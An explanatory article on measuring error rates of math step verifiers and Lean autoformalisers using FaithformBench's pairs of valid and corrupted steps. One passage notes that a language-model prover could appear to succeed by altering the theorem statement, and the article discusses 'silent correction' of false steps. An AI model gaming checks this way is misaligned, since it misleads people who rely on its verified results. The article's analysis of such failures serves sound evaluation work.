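# Measuring the error rates of reasoning-step verifiers with corrupted valid steps

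## Reasoning steps, step verifiers and their two kinds of error

A reasoning step is a piece of text that draws a conclusion from assumptions that it either states or takes from earlier in the argument. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually solve math problems by writing a series of these steps. A step verifier is an automatic system that accepts or rejects a single step. Developers use step verifiers to pick the best of several solutions to a problem and to reward a model for sound reasoning during training. In both uses, the verifier's mistakes carry over into the result. One way to measure how often a verifier errs is to take steps that people have good reason to think valid, corrupt a copy of each, and count the verifier's mistakes on both sets.

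*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of mathematical steps, each paired with a corrupted copy. One step, from a primary-school word problem about candies, computes the number of orange candies as 2 × 54 = 108. The corrupted copy changes the result to 118. A good verifier accepts the original and rejects the copy. But when the researchers gave the corrupted copy to StepFun, a language model that translates mathematics into a formal language, it produced a theorem with the correct product, 108, as its conclusion. That theorem is easy to prove, so a verifier that relied on the translation would accept the incorrect step.

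### Validity and truth

A step is valid if its conclusion follows from its assumptions, even if the conclusion is false. An invalid step can still reach a true conclusion.

Suppose the mistake about the candies has already happened, and the next step is "There are 118 orange candies and 10 lemon candies, so there are 128 in all." The total is false, since there are only 108 orange candies, but the step is valid because 128 follows from the numbers it starts with. The step "17 is odd, so 17 is prime" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because 9 is odd and not prime. Arithmetic is a convenient but slightly misleading first example, because a bare product such as 2 × 54 = 118 assumes nothing beyond the rules of arithmetic, so there is no difference between its being true and its being valid.

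Someone looking for the place where a solution went wrong needs this distinction, because the verifier should reject the multiplication and accept the addition after it, even though both lines contain a wrong number. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter in the manual of the proof-checking language Lean, gives an extreme case in two lines of code, which assume a false statement and prove 2 = 5 from it. The inference is valid even though the conclusion is false.

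### Two families of verifier

Some verifiers take the text of a step as input and return a score or a verdict. The best known are process reward models, which are language models trained to score each step of a solution (outcome reward models score the solution as a whole). Someone has to choose the threshold below which a step is rejected. The score also may not measure validity. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe* that process reward models are typically trained to estimate the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. They call this prospective verification and contrast it with retrospective verification, which checks whether the step just taken is correct. A valid step that leads to a dead end could reasonably get a low score in prospective verification, but it must pass retrospective verification.

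Language-model judges belong to the same family. A judge is a general-purpose model that receives the step, its context and a written instruction to decide whether the step is right. It may explain its verdict, but the explanation is also model-written text, and no program can check it mechanically. Liu and colleagues similarly complain that process reward models give scores without checkable evidence.

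The other family tries to supply such evidence. A formaliser, usually a language model, translates the step into a statement in a formal language. A prover, often another language model, then searches for a proof that a computer can check. *Safe* is a system of this kind, and *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026) lists several relatives, including one that formalises whole candidate answers instead of single steps. It also notes a shared drawback, which is that they translate each statement from scratch, so the work of formalising grows in proportion to the number of statements. According to Liu and colleagues, checking one step this way takes roughly four to eight times as many model queries as a process reward model needs.

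### What Lean checks and what it cannot

Most of the pipelines discussed here use Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, which comes with a program that checks the proofs. Cornish and colleagues give a compact example. In English, the step assumes of three real numbers that a > b and b > c, and concludes that a > c. A faithful translation is:

```
theorem transitivity :
  ∀ (a b c : ℝ) (p : a > b) (q : b > c), a > c := by sorry
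```

The part before the last comma states the premises, which are that a, b and c are real numbers, a is greater than b, and b is greater than c. The letters p and q are only labels. The conclusion comes after that comma. Because the premises are part of the theorem, proving it shows that the conclusion follows from them, and so that the step is valid.

In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. It rests on an axiom that can prove anything, according to Lean's manual, so Lean compiles a theorem that ends in "sorry" and prints only a warning. This is useful for checking a translation before anyone has a proof, but the check is very weak. Compiling tests only whether the statement is well formed, so a theorem that claims 2 × 54 = 118 compiles just as well as one that claims 2 × 54 = 108.

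The statement is tested only when the prover replaces "sorry" with a proof and runs it through the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs. If the kernel accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the premises, together with the definitions, theorems and axioms that the file declares or imports. This is true however the prover found the proof, so a language model can guess many times and the kernel will reject the bad guesses. To show that a statement is false, the prover has to prove its negation. Often it proves neither, and the result is inconclusive because the statement could be false or just hard to prove.

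This guarantee has two limits, one of them mostly technical. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, meaning that they may exploit bugs or mislead the user, and recommends stricter checks for them than for honest human work. In the strictest check, someone writes the theorem in a trusted file, and a separate tool confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem. This matters when a verifier uses a language model as its prover, because the model could otherwise appear to succeed by altering the theorem statement.

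The other limit is more fundamental, because no amount of proof checking can establish that the formal statement matches the English sentence, which is not part of the kernel's input. The Lean Language Reference separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and every check it lists, even the strictest, assumes that the formal statement is the intended one. In the candy example, the proof that 2 × 54 = 108 can be flawless and still be irrelevant to a step that claimed 118.

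### One step through the Safe pipeline

*Safe* shows how these parts work together in a verifier. One problem in the paper asks for the original price of a shirt that sells for $14.40 after a 60% discount. Liu and colleagues first have a language model write several solutions, then have a language model split each one into steps. (If the output of the split is unusable, they divide the text at full stops and line breaks instead, which can break a sentence at a decimal point.) One of the resulting steps is "So, the original price of the shirt was $36."

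The formaliser, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives the problem and the step, along with a few hand-picked examples of good translations. It may answer that the step needs no verification, though its instructions demand a check of every numerical operation. For the shirt it produces a theorem with two premises and a conclusion:

```
theorem test (sale_price original_price : ℝ)
  (h₀ : sale_price = 14.40)
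  (h₁ : sale_price = 0.4 * original_price) :
  original_price = 36 := by sorry
```

Neither premise appears in the sentence about $36. The formaliser had to recover both from the problem and translate "60% off" into multiplication by 0.4. It gets up to three attempts in total to produce a theorem that compiles. The prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then has up to sixteen attempts at a proof. Here a short proof is enough. It substitutes 14.40 for the sale price and then applies a routine for linear arithmetic.

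Each step thus ends in one of four states: no verification required, formalisation failed, proof found, or proof failed. Because single states are unreliable, Liu and colleagues feed the whole sequence of states into a small neural network, which scores the solution between 0 and 1, rather than discard every solution with an unproved step. They then multiply this score by one from a process reward model, after weighting, and select the solution with the highest product.

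Liu and colleagues ran the formaliser on 43,652 steps from solutions to competition problems and report that it translated 72.2% of them into statements that Lean could compile, although their counts (30,809 out of 43,652) give 70.6%. Both figures understate how well the formaliser wrote Lean, because it had declared that most of the remaining steps did not need verification. The prover found proofs for 81.2% of the statements that compiled.

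The fact that a statement compiles is little evidence that it means the same as its step. Liu and colleagues therefore asked a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each of the 30,809 compiled statements matched its step. It rated 80.9% of them good, 0.4% fair and 18.6% poor. These ratings are themselves a language model's judgments, and they do not show whether the poor translations made sound steps unprovable or unsound ones provable.

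The proof results can't settle this either. Of the steps with a proof, 56.7% came from solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps where the proof attempt failed. The difference is in the expected direction, but these percentages describe the final answers of whole solutions. A solution with one bad step may contain nine valid ones, and proving those nine would be correct.

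### False positives and false negatives

Identifying a verifier's errors requires knowing, for each step, whether it is valid and what the verifier decided. These two facts can combine in four ways.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Step is valid** | correct acceptance | false negative |
| **Step is invalid** | false positive | correct rejection |

A false positive, here and in everything that follows, is an invalid step that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a valid step that it rejects. The corresponding rates each have their own denominator:

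- false positive rate = invalid steps accepted ÷ invalid steps tested
- false negative rate = valid steps rejected ÷ valid steps tested

Other papers may use these terms the other way around. When the purpose is to detect errors, it is natural to call an error the "positive" case, so a false positive is a valid step that the system flags as wrong. This convention swaps the two labels but doesn't change the numbers.

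The shirt problem shows how one bad translation can cause both errors even when the kernel works correctly. If the formaliser had confused "60% off" with "60% of" and written 0.6 in the second premise, the formal version of the valid step that gives $36 would be false, and the verifier would reject the step. If the step had wrongly given $24 instead, its formal version would be provable, because 0.6 × 24 is 14.40, and the verifier would accept it.

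The published prompt for *Safe* contains something close to the first case. One of its example translations is of a step that sets x = 2 in the equation ax + 3 = x − 5 and correctly derives a = −3. The printed Lean version has the premise x = 3 instead, which gives a = −5/3. The printed theorem is therefore false, and a verifier that used it would reject a valid step. The mistake may be in the prompt itself or only in the paper.

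The same system can also have quite different false negative rates depending on how inconclusive results are counted. If a pipeline rejects every statement it doesn't prove, a valid step that is merely too hard for the prover becomes a false negative. Cornish and colleagues record a false negative only when the prover refutes the formal version of a valid step.

### Why valid steps are not enough

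The share of correct steps that a verifier rejects is an estimate of its false negative rate. Correct steps cannot reveal false positives, however many are tested, because a false positive is an invalid step that the verifier accepts. Cornish and colleagues observe that existing methods for assessing formalisers also typically assume correct input.

A verifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score on that test, and so would a formaliser that translated every step into 0 = 0. These cases are unrealistic, but the candy example is a realistic version of the same problem. Given the step 2 × 54 = 108, a formaliser that copies the step's claim and one that silently corrects arithmetic errors will produce the same theorem, so even an expert can't tell them apart from their output on this step. Their outputs differ only when the step is wrong. If it claims 118, the first formaliser produces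 a false statement and the second a true one.

Testing a verifier properly requires both valid and invalid steps. Suppose two verifiers each accept 90 of 100 valid steps, giving both a false negative rate of 10%. If one accepts 5 of 100 invalid steps and the other accepts 60, the second misses most mistakes, but a test on valid steps alone would not show this. On invalid steps alone, a verifier that rejected everything would look flawless. Invalid steps can come from real solutions, if people find and label the mistakes by hand, or from deliberately corrupting valid steps, which is how Cornish and colleagues obtained 12,784 pairs.

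## How pairs of valid and corrupted steps expose a faulty formaliser

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches its step, so Cornish and colleagues look at whether the statement is true or false. It should be true for a valid step and false for a corrupted one. If a valid step yields a false statement, or a corrupted step yields a true one, the formaliser has mistranslated the step. This test doesn't need a correct translation for comparison, which somebody would have to write because the steps in a language model's solution don't come with one.

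### Two assumptions

The method starts with N reasoning steps and a corrupted copy of each. It assumes that a high proportion of the originals are valid and that a high proportion of the corrupted copies are invalid. In FaithformBench, the evidence that the originals are valid comes from people who checked whole solutions. The evidence that the corrupted copies are invalid comes mostly from language models, which judged about 2% of the copies to be still valid.

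Exceptions to these assumptions can make a formaliser look worse than it is. If a corrupted step is still valid, a perfect formaliser will translate it into a true statement, and the method will count this as an error. But each exception can add at most one undeserved error. If 2 out of 100 corrupted steps are still valid, they can add at most 2 percentage points to the measured false positive rate, which could fully explain a rate of 2% but not one of 30%. The same reasoning applies to invalid originals and the false negative rate.

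### Three kinds of mistranslation

The previous section's step about three real numbers assumes a > b and b > c, and concludes a > c. Cornish and colleagues corrupt it by changing the conclusion to c > a. A faithful formaliser would keep the meaning of both versions, so it would produce one true theorem and one false one.

*Error induction* occurs when the formaliser turns a valid step into a false formal statement. For example, given the step "a > b and b > c, so a > c", the formaliser might drop the premise b > c. The theorem would then claim that a > c whenever a > b, which is false for a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3.

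*Silent correction* means that the formaliser turns an invalid step into a true formal statement. For example, it might replace the corrupted step's wrong conclusion, c > a, with the correct one, a > c. The term also covers cases where the formaliser keeps c > a as the conclusion but adds it to the premises, since every statement follows from itself.

*Semantic drift* covers the remaining cases, in which the formal statement has the right truth value but the wrong meaning. If the formaliser weakens the conclusion of the valid step from a > c to a ≥ c, the theorem is still true, but it claims less than the step did. Only this kind of mistranslation escapes a test of truth values. (If the formaliser produces no usable statement at all, Cornish and colleagues count that as unfaithful too.)

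Testing both members of a pair is useful because many mistranslations change the truth value of only one of them. For example, dropping the assumption b > c makes a theorem stronger, because the same conclusion must then hold under fewer assumptions. The valid step's theorem becomes false, so the test catches the error. The corrupted step's theorem was already false and stays false when strengthened, so testing that step alone would miss the error.

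The opposite happens if the formaliser adds c > a to the premises of both versions. The premises then contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from them. The theorem for the valid step remains true and reveals no fault, but the theorem for the corrupted step also becomes true, which is silent correction. Valid steps can expose translations that are stronger than the original step, and corrupted steps can expose translations that are weaker, but only if the mistranslation changes the theorem's truth value.

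### Proved, refuted or inconclusive

The prover tries to prove both the formal statement and its negation, and the result is "proved" or "refuted" depending on which proof it finds.

The negation is easy to misread. The theorem for the corrupted step claims that c > a for *all* real numbers with a > b and b > c. Its negation claims only that there is at least one exception:

```
∃ (a b c : ℝ) (p : a > b) (q : b > c), ¬(c > a)
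```

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 are such an exception, so they refute the theorem. One exception is enough, even when the conclusion is sometimes right. For example, the step "x² = 4, so x = 2" is invalid because x could be −2. The prover can refute it with −2 alone and doesn't need to prove that x is never 2, which is false. In the software, Cornish and colleagues put the negation sign in front of the whole theorem, which is equivalent to saying that an exception exists.

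The result is inconclusive if the prover proves neither the statement nor its negation. No prover can always avoid this, because Lean's axioms do not settle every statement. Cornish and colleagues also record a result as inconclusive when the prover's proof does not compile, or when the prover alters the theorem instead of proving it as given. They record "proved" or "refuted" only when Lean's kernel has accepted a proof.

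### The four statistics

Cornish and colleagues turn these outcomes into four numbers:

- false negative rate (FNR) = valid steps with a refuted translation ÷ N
- false positive rate (FPR) = corrupted steps with a proved translation ÷ N
- autoformalisation failure rate (AFFR) = failed translations of either kind of step ÷ 2N
- unfaithfulness lower bound (UFLB) = FNR/2 + FPR/2 + AFFR

A translation fails if, for example, the formaliser exceeds its output length limit or writes a theorem that does not compile. The formula halves FNR and FPR because each is a share of N steps, while UFLB is a share of all 2N inputs.

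Suppose N = 100, the prover refutes the translations of 5 valid steps and proves the translations of 30 corrupted ones, and 20 translations fail. Then FNR is 0.05, FPR is 0.30 and AFFR is 20/200, or 0.10. This gives UFLB = 0.025 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.275. Counting the failures among the 200 inputs directly gives the same result, (5 + 30 + 20)/200 = 0.275. No input is counted twice, because a failed translation never reaches the prover.

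UFLB measures the formaliser, not the error rate of a verifier that uses it. If the translation of a corrupted step fails, a verifier that accepts only proved steps will correctly reject the step. The failure still counts towards UFLB because the formaliser has not expressed the step's meaning in Lean.

### Why the result is a lower bound

If the two assumptions hold, the formaliser in this example was unfaithful on at least 27.5% of the inputs. The true share may be higher, since UFLB excludes semantic drift and any error induction or silent correction that the prover could not establish.

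A weak prover therefore makes the bound looser but not wrong. Suppose a weaker prover had found only 3 of the 5 refutations and 18 of the 30 proofs. The other 14 results would have been inconclusive, and UFLB would have fallen to (3 + 18 + 20)/200 = 0.205. The formaliser would still have been unfaithful on at least that share of the inputs. A weak prover cannot add failures, because the kernel would reject a bad proof.

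For the same reason, a low UFLB is not very informative. For example, a formaliser could translate every step into Fermat's Last Theorem, which is true but very hard to prove. The statement compiles, and a small prover with a few attempts won't prove it, so all four statistics are zero. Yet this formaliser silently corrects every invalid step, since it always produces a true statement. A stronger prover would raise the measured FPR from 0 to 100% with no change in the formaliser.

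Even with a perfect prover, a low UFLB would not certify that a formaliser is faithful. Cornish and colleagues describe a degenerate formaliser that outputs 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one. It gets a perfect UFLB, although its output preserves only whether the step was valid.

This formaliser would also make a flawless verifier, since the prover would accept every valid step and reject every invalid one. But the proofs would not be evidence that the steps are valid, because the formaliser would have to judge each step before translating it, and proving 0 = 0 would add nothing to that judgement. Anyone who relied on the verdict would be trusting a language model, which the translation into Lean was supposed to avoid.

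### Reading both results of a pair together

The four statistics treat valid and corrupted steps separately. Cornish and colleagues also look at the two results for each pair together and name the combinations. The counts below are invented but match the example above, with N = 100, 5 refuted valid steps and 30 proved corrupted steps.

| Valid step | Corrupted step | Name | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
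| proved | refuted | faithfulness | 36 |
| proved | proved | sycophancy | 24 |
| refuted | refuted | abstention | 3 |
| refuted | proved | inversion | 1 |
| at least one result inconclusive or translation failed | | inconclusive | 36 |

"Sycophancy" usually refers to a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, even when the user is wrong. Here it means that the formaliser replaces a false claim with a provable one, so a verifier that used the translation would approve the step.

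Cornish and colleagues regard these names as mainly suggestive, and the a > b > c example shows why. If a formaliser always drops the premise b > c, the prover can refute both translations, and the pair counts as abstention. They conjecture that abstention may happen when a step is too difficult for the formaliser. Here, though, the formaliser has made the same simple mistake twice rather than abstained. The label "faithfulness" is no more reliable, because the degenerate formaliser would receive it on every pair.

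The table also misses some errors that the separate statistics count. The prover proved 30 of the corrupted steps, but only 25 of these appear under sycophancy and inversion. The other five belong to pairs whose valid step was undecided, so the table counts them as inconclusive, even though the silent correction is certain. The share of sycophantic pairs therefore cannot exceed the FPR and can be well below it.

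### The trouble with comparing formalisers

FPR is harder to interpret when comparing two formalisers, because N includes the inconclusive cases. A formaliser can get a low FPR either by preserving errors or by writing statements that the prover cannot decide.

In the example, the prover proved 30 of the 100 corrupted steps and refuted 40. Of the remaining 30, 18 were inconclusive and 12 had no usable translation. Call this formaliser A. Now suppose that formaliser B always produces Lean that compiles, but in a needlessly complicated form, so that the prover proves 15 of the corrupted steps, refutes 10 and gets nowhere with 75. B's FPR is 0.15, half that of A. An alternative is to count only the decided cases:

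- false positive rate among decided cases = proved ÷ (proved + refuted)

For A this is 30/70, or 43%, and for B it is 15/25, or 60%. The ranking has reversed.

The alternative rate can also be biased, because it assumes that the undecided statements resemble the decided ones, and they may not. Refuting a false statement may take only one numerical counterexample, while proving a true one may take a long argument. If so, the undecided cases will contain a larger share of true statements than the decided ones, and the rate among decided cases will still be too low. With a different prover or a different kind of mathematics, it could be too high.

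The raw counts limit how many corrupted steps each formaliser could have turned into true statements. For formaliser A, the number is between 30 and 48, depending on how many of the 18 inconclusive statements are true. For B, it is between 15 and 90. Because these ranges overlap, we cannot tell from the data which formaliser silently corrects more errors. Calculating such ranges requires the numbers of proved, refuted, inconclusive and failed cases, and Cornish and colleagues list all four.

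UFLB has a similar weakness. If A's developers replaced every theorem that failed to compile with one that compiled but was too hard to prove, A's UFLB would go down, though its translations might be no better. More generally, a formaliser with a lower bound of 0.15 can be unfaithful more often than one with a lower bound of 0.275. Cornish and colleagues nevertheless use UFLB to rank formalisers. The ranking is most convincing when few results are inconclusive, but they report that inconclusive pairs were common for three of the four specialised formalisers they tested.

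### Comparison with a gold translation

Other tests of formalisers use a gold formalisation, which is an expert-written or expert-checked formal statement of the same English text. Deciding whether the formaliser's output, the candidate, matches it is hard because two statements can look different and mean the same thing. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposed BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence), in which a language model tries to derive the candidate from the gold statement in Lean, and then the gold statement from the candidate. The candidate passes if both derivations succeed. On 200 expert-labelled pairs, BEq agreed with the experts in 90.5% of cases and never accepted a candidate they had rejected.

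BEq allows the language model only eleven of Lean's proof commands. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) explains that without such a restriction, the test would accept unrelated theorems as equivalent. For example, "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean because the library contains proofs of both. To derive one from the other, a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion directly.

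This shows how coarse a test of truth values is. An unrestricted equivalence test against a gold translation would accept any true statement as the translation of a valid step, and any false statement as the translation of an invalid one, provided the prover could determine their truth values. FaithformBench also separates true statements from false ones, but without a gold translation. The restrictions in BEq allow finer distinctions, but someone has to write the reference translation.

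They also make the test miss many correct translations. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that BEq recognised only 46.7% of the correct translations in a set of competition problems and 16.3% in a set of undergraduate mathematics. In *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), BEq+, a version that uses fixed proof strategies instead of a language model, recognised 48.3% in another collection. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) notes that a verdict of "not equivalent" from BEq+ may mean only that the search for a proof failed. Its own evaluator, ACE, counts inconclusive cases separately.

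So a match with the gold translation is fairly strong evidence that a translation is faithful, while a mismatch is weak evidence that it isn't. With FaithformBench, a failure is strong evidence of unfaithfulness, while a pass is weak evidence of faithfulness. The two approaches are more useful together than either alone, at least where gold translations exist.

Even a match is not conclusive. Li and colleagues stress-tested BEq+ on 100 pairs of statements that were not equivalent, half of them constructed to fool such tests, and it accepted 54. On ordinary benchmark pairs, it wrongly accepted only 10 out of 934. Li and colleagues' own program, which inspects how each proof uses the assumed statement, wrongly accepted none in either test. Like BEq+, it relies on the reference translation, so it will accept a candidate that repeats a mistake in the reference.

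GTED compares two statements without using proofs. It turns each statement into a tree of operators and their arguments, and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. It divides this count by the size of the larger tree and subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity score. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. In experiments by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, these verdicts agreed with human judgements in about 70% of cases.

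Edit distance seems badly suited to corrupted steps in particular. If a step claims that 2 × 54 = 118 and the formaliser writes 108, the two trees differ in a single number. That difference would hardly change the score of a long theorem, although it decides whether the theorem is true. The corruption in FaithformBench is deliberately small, so silent corrections will often be this small too.

### Language-model judges

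A language-model judge can compare the formal statement with the English text directly, without a gold translation or a prover. It could detect that a formaliser has replaced a > c with a ≥ c, which no test of truth values can. But it may also miss a mistranslation or flag a faithful translation, so the number of flags is not a lower bound on the number of mistranslations.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues complain that such judges give different answers on different runs, depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and overlook small differences that change the meaning. In the GTED paper's comparison, a majority vote of sixteen answers from DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people in 68.3% of cases for the competition problems and 69.9% for the undergraduate mathematics. GTED's tree comparison did about as well, agreeing with people in 70.7% and 69.9% of cases.

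### Drift that truth values cannot reveal

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, a workshop paper, give a good example of a translation that is provable and wrong. The English sentence is "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded.) Writing K for the set and f for the function, a faithful translation ends with the first line below, and a mistranslation ends with the second:

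```
exists x in K, forall y in K, f y <= f x
forall y in K, exists x in K, f y <= f x
```

The faithful version claims that a single point x gives the largest value of f. In the other version, x can vary with y, so choosing x = y trivially proves it for any function on any set. If a step with this conclusion appeared in FaithformBench, the prover would prove the mistranslation, and the result would look exactly like that of a faithful formaliser.

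Mohammad and Sheikh also give a translation that omits the condition that K is not empty. This one is false because an empty set has no point at which f could reach a maximum. They treat both mistranslations as drift, but in Cornish and colleagues' terms the omission is error induction, which a refutation would expose. The mistake is less obvious than it looks because the English sentence also omits the condition, which a mathematician would supply by convention.

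In their slides, Mohammad and Sheikh sort drift into four classes. The formaliser may swap "for every" and "there exists" (as above), leave out a premise, make the conclusion more general than the original, or change the type of an object (for example, from real to rational numbers). According to their pilot study of 400 translations, these classes cover 94% of the drift that people found.

They then tested several ways of detecting such errors on a collection of theorems with deliberate mistranslations. One method flagged every translation that the prover could not prove, which is a rough substitute for checking truth values. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful translations, it detected 41% of the mistranslations overall. It did best on missing premises (62%), which often make a theorem false, and worst on changes of type (18%). A language-model judge detected 63%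 overall. The abstract attributes the 41% to a check that the statement compiles, but the results table gives 11% for that check. The published breakdown of the collection also adds up to 2,132 pairs, not the stated 2,183.

In Mohammad and Sheikh's own method, a language model proposes statements that should follow from the English text or imply it, and Lean tests whether they also follow from the formal translation or imply it. They report that this detects 89.6% of the mistranslations, but their theory has the problem that Li and colleagues describe. The theory defines a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent to the formalisations that competent mathematicians would accept. Both versions of the maximum theorem are provable, so they are provably equivalent, and the trivial one is faithful by this definition. In practice the method can still distinguish them, because each proof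 attempt is limited to 30 seconds, which may be too short to prove a theorem from scratch. With a strong enough prover, the method could no longer do so.

Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge that their method would miss some drift. In their example, the formaliser takes the theorem "Every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective" and writes it for monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses. They regard this as a harmless-looking change of convention that leaves every consequence intact, but the monoid version is false. Addition maps pairs of natural numbers to natural numbers, and the only pair it maps to 0 is (0, 0), so its kernel is trivial. It is not injective, because it maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A prover that found this counterexample would refute the translation, and FaithformBench would count it as error induction.

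## Where the valid steps come from and how sure their validity is

FaithformBench takes its valid steps from solutions that language models wrote and people checked. Cornish and colleagues started with 3,400 such solutions and kept the 1,179 in which the checkers had found no error. A language model then split these into 15,082 steps. Of these, 2,298 only introduce notation or assign a value, as in "Let x = 5", so there is nothing to verify. The other 12,784 form the valid half of the benchmark.

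The validity of the 12,784 steps depends on the human labels for whole solutions and on whether the language model kept each step together with the premises it needs, because no person labelled every step individually.

### How people checked the solutions

The solutions come from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models can find the first mistake in mathematical reasoning. The problems come from four public collections: GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (up to olympiad level). Twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some put a paragraph break after every line and others used hardly any, so Zheng and colleagues had another model reset the breaks to make each paragraph one complete step.

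The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an entrance test. For each solution, they marked the first faulty paragraph or reported that there was none. Faults included wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. Counting missing justifications as faults makes the standard stricter than validity, because a conclusion can follow from its assumptions even if the writer doesn't explain why.

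Even doctoral students hesitated over the olympiad problems, so the annotators received a reference solution. This presumably made them more accurate, but it may also have made them more lenient towards solutions that reached the same answer as the reference.

Three people annotated each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined them until three had given the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed, and they lost about 30% of the solutions during annotation. They also removed the solutions (under 1%) that had a wrong final answer but no error the annotators could find.

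The votes give a rough idea of how reliable the labels are. For about 140 of the 1,179 error-free solutions (12%), at least one annotator reported an error while three others found none. If the dissenters were always right and each of these solutions contained one invalid step, about 140 of the 12,784 steps (1.1%) would be invalid. Later steps that build on the mistake can still be valid, so they would not add to this number. The true figure could be higher, since a solution can contain several mistakes and annotators can unanimously miss one.

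### Correct answers with faulty steps

A correct final answer doesn't show that the steps leading to it are valid. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Keeping every solution with a correct final answer would still take much less work than checking the steps, because a program can compare answers.

ProcessBench shows how common this is. Its 1,700 solutions with a correct answer include 521 (31%) in which the annotators found a faulty step, and the share rises steeply with difficulty:

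| Problem set | Solutions with a correct answer | Error-free | Share with a faulty step | First three annotators unanimous on error-free solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 193 | 3.5% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 500 | 406 | 18.8% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 339 | 32.2% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 241 | 51.8% | 80.1% |

Filtering by final answer would therefore work fairly well for primary-school problems. More than half of the Omni-MATH solutions it kept would contain a mistake, though most of their steps might still be valid.

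A related shortcut with the same weakness is to have a model continue the solution from a step many times and score the step by the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues object that these scores depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations, and that a model can reach the correct answer from a faulty step.

### From a solution to single steps

A paragraph of a solution rarely states all the premises it relies on, as with the sentence about the $36 shirt. Cornish and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, convert each solution into a dependency graph. Each node is one step, linked to the earlier steps it relies on, called its parents. No step can depend on itself, even indirectly, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). A reasoning step in FaithformBench is a node together with its parents.

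*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of graph to translate whole proofs. It turns each step into a lemma, a small theorem that later steps can use.

The graphs divide the text more finely than the annotators did. An error-free solution in ProcessBench has about seven paragraphs on average, but GPT-5.2 produced almost thirteen nodes per solution. So one human judgement that a paragraph had no error often covers two nodes.

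A missing link can make a valid step look invalid. Suppose a solution to the shirt problem contains the steps "0.4 × P = 14.40" and "so P = 36". If the graph omits the link between them, the second step has no premise, and its literal translation is the claim that every real number P equals 36. The prover will refute this, and the benchmark will record a false negative, although the mistake was in the graph. An extra link is much less serious, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

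GPT-5.2 also sorted the steps into seven types, including computation, logical inference, substitution and "declarative". The researchers set aside the 2,298 declarative steps because a statement like "Let x = 5" can't be valid or invalid on its own, but they kept these steps as context for later steps that depend on them as premises.

It isn't always clear whether a step is a definition. One step that stayed in the benchmark reads "Change = (amount paid) – (total cost)". This could be a fact about shopping or a definition of the word "change", which would leave nothing to prove. The corrupted copy has a plus sign instead of the minus. If the original is a definition, the copy is an odd definition rather than an invalid inference.

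### Audits of the extraction

Cornish and colleagues inspected 210 nodes by hand. They judged the graph correct for 100% of the nodes from GSM8K, 94.2% from MATH, 95.6% from OlympiadBench and 96.7% from Omni-MATH. The mistakes were missing links, unnecessary links and unnecessary nodes. None of the mistakes removed a premise that the step needed.

There may be such cases among the 12,784 nodes even though none turned up in the 210 sampled. If the sample was random, the rate could be as high as about 1.4% at the 95% confidence level, or roughly 180 steps, which would still be a small share of the benchmark.

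In a second audit, people checked whether 200 steps were declarative and agreed with the model on 95.5% of them. In most of the nine disagreements, the model considered the step declarative and the person did not. Such a mistake removes a usable step from the benchmark but does not add an unusable one.

The researchers also had GPT-5.2 review its own work. It rated its dependency links as almost perfect and found no errors in how it had sorted steps into declarative and other. This is weak evidence, because a model that misreads a step when building the graph may misread it the same way when checking it. The second audit supports this suspicion, since people disagreed with 4.5% of the verdicts in a sample from data that the model had rated as free of errors.

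### What the formaliser is shown

The annotators could see the problem when they judged each paragraph, so "no error" meant that the step was right given the problem. A formaliser can be expected to translate the step correctly only if it also has the problem. *Safe* provides the problem along with every step, but it is less certain that FaithformBench does.

The graph-building prompt for GPT-5.2 includes an instruction, in capital letters, to leave the problem statement out of the nodes. A step that draws directly on the problem may therefore have no parent that contains its premise. In the shirt example, "0.4 × P = 14.40" comes from the problem alone. Such a node and its parents would form an incomplete reasoning step even if every link in the graph were correct, and an audit of the links alone could fail to detect the missing premise.

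Cornish and colleagues don't say outright whether the formaliser also received the problem. Their data fields include the text of the step, the text of its parents and the problem's identifier, but not the text of the problem. A program could use the identifier to look that text up. Their prompt for general-purpose models has a slot labelled "CONTEXT", which in one worked example contains what looks like part of a word problem, about a man with $5000 who receives money from two banks. But they don't define what went into that slot during the experiments.

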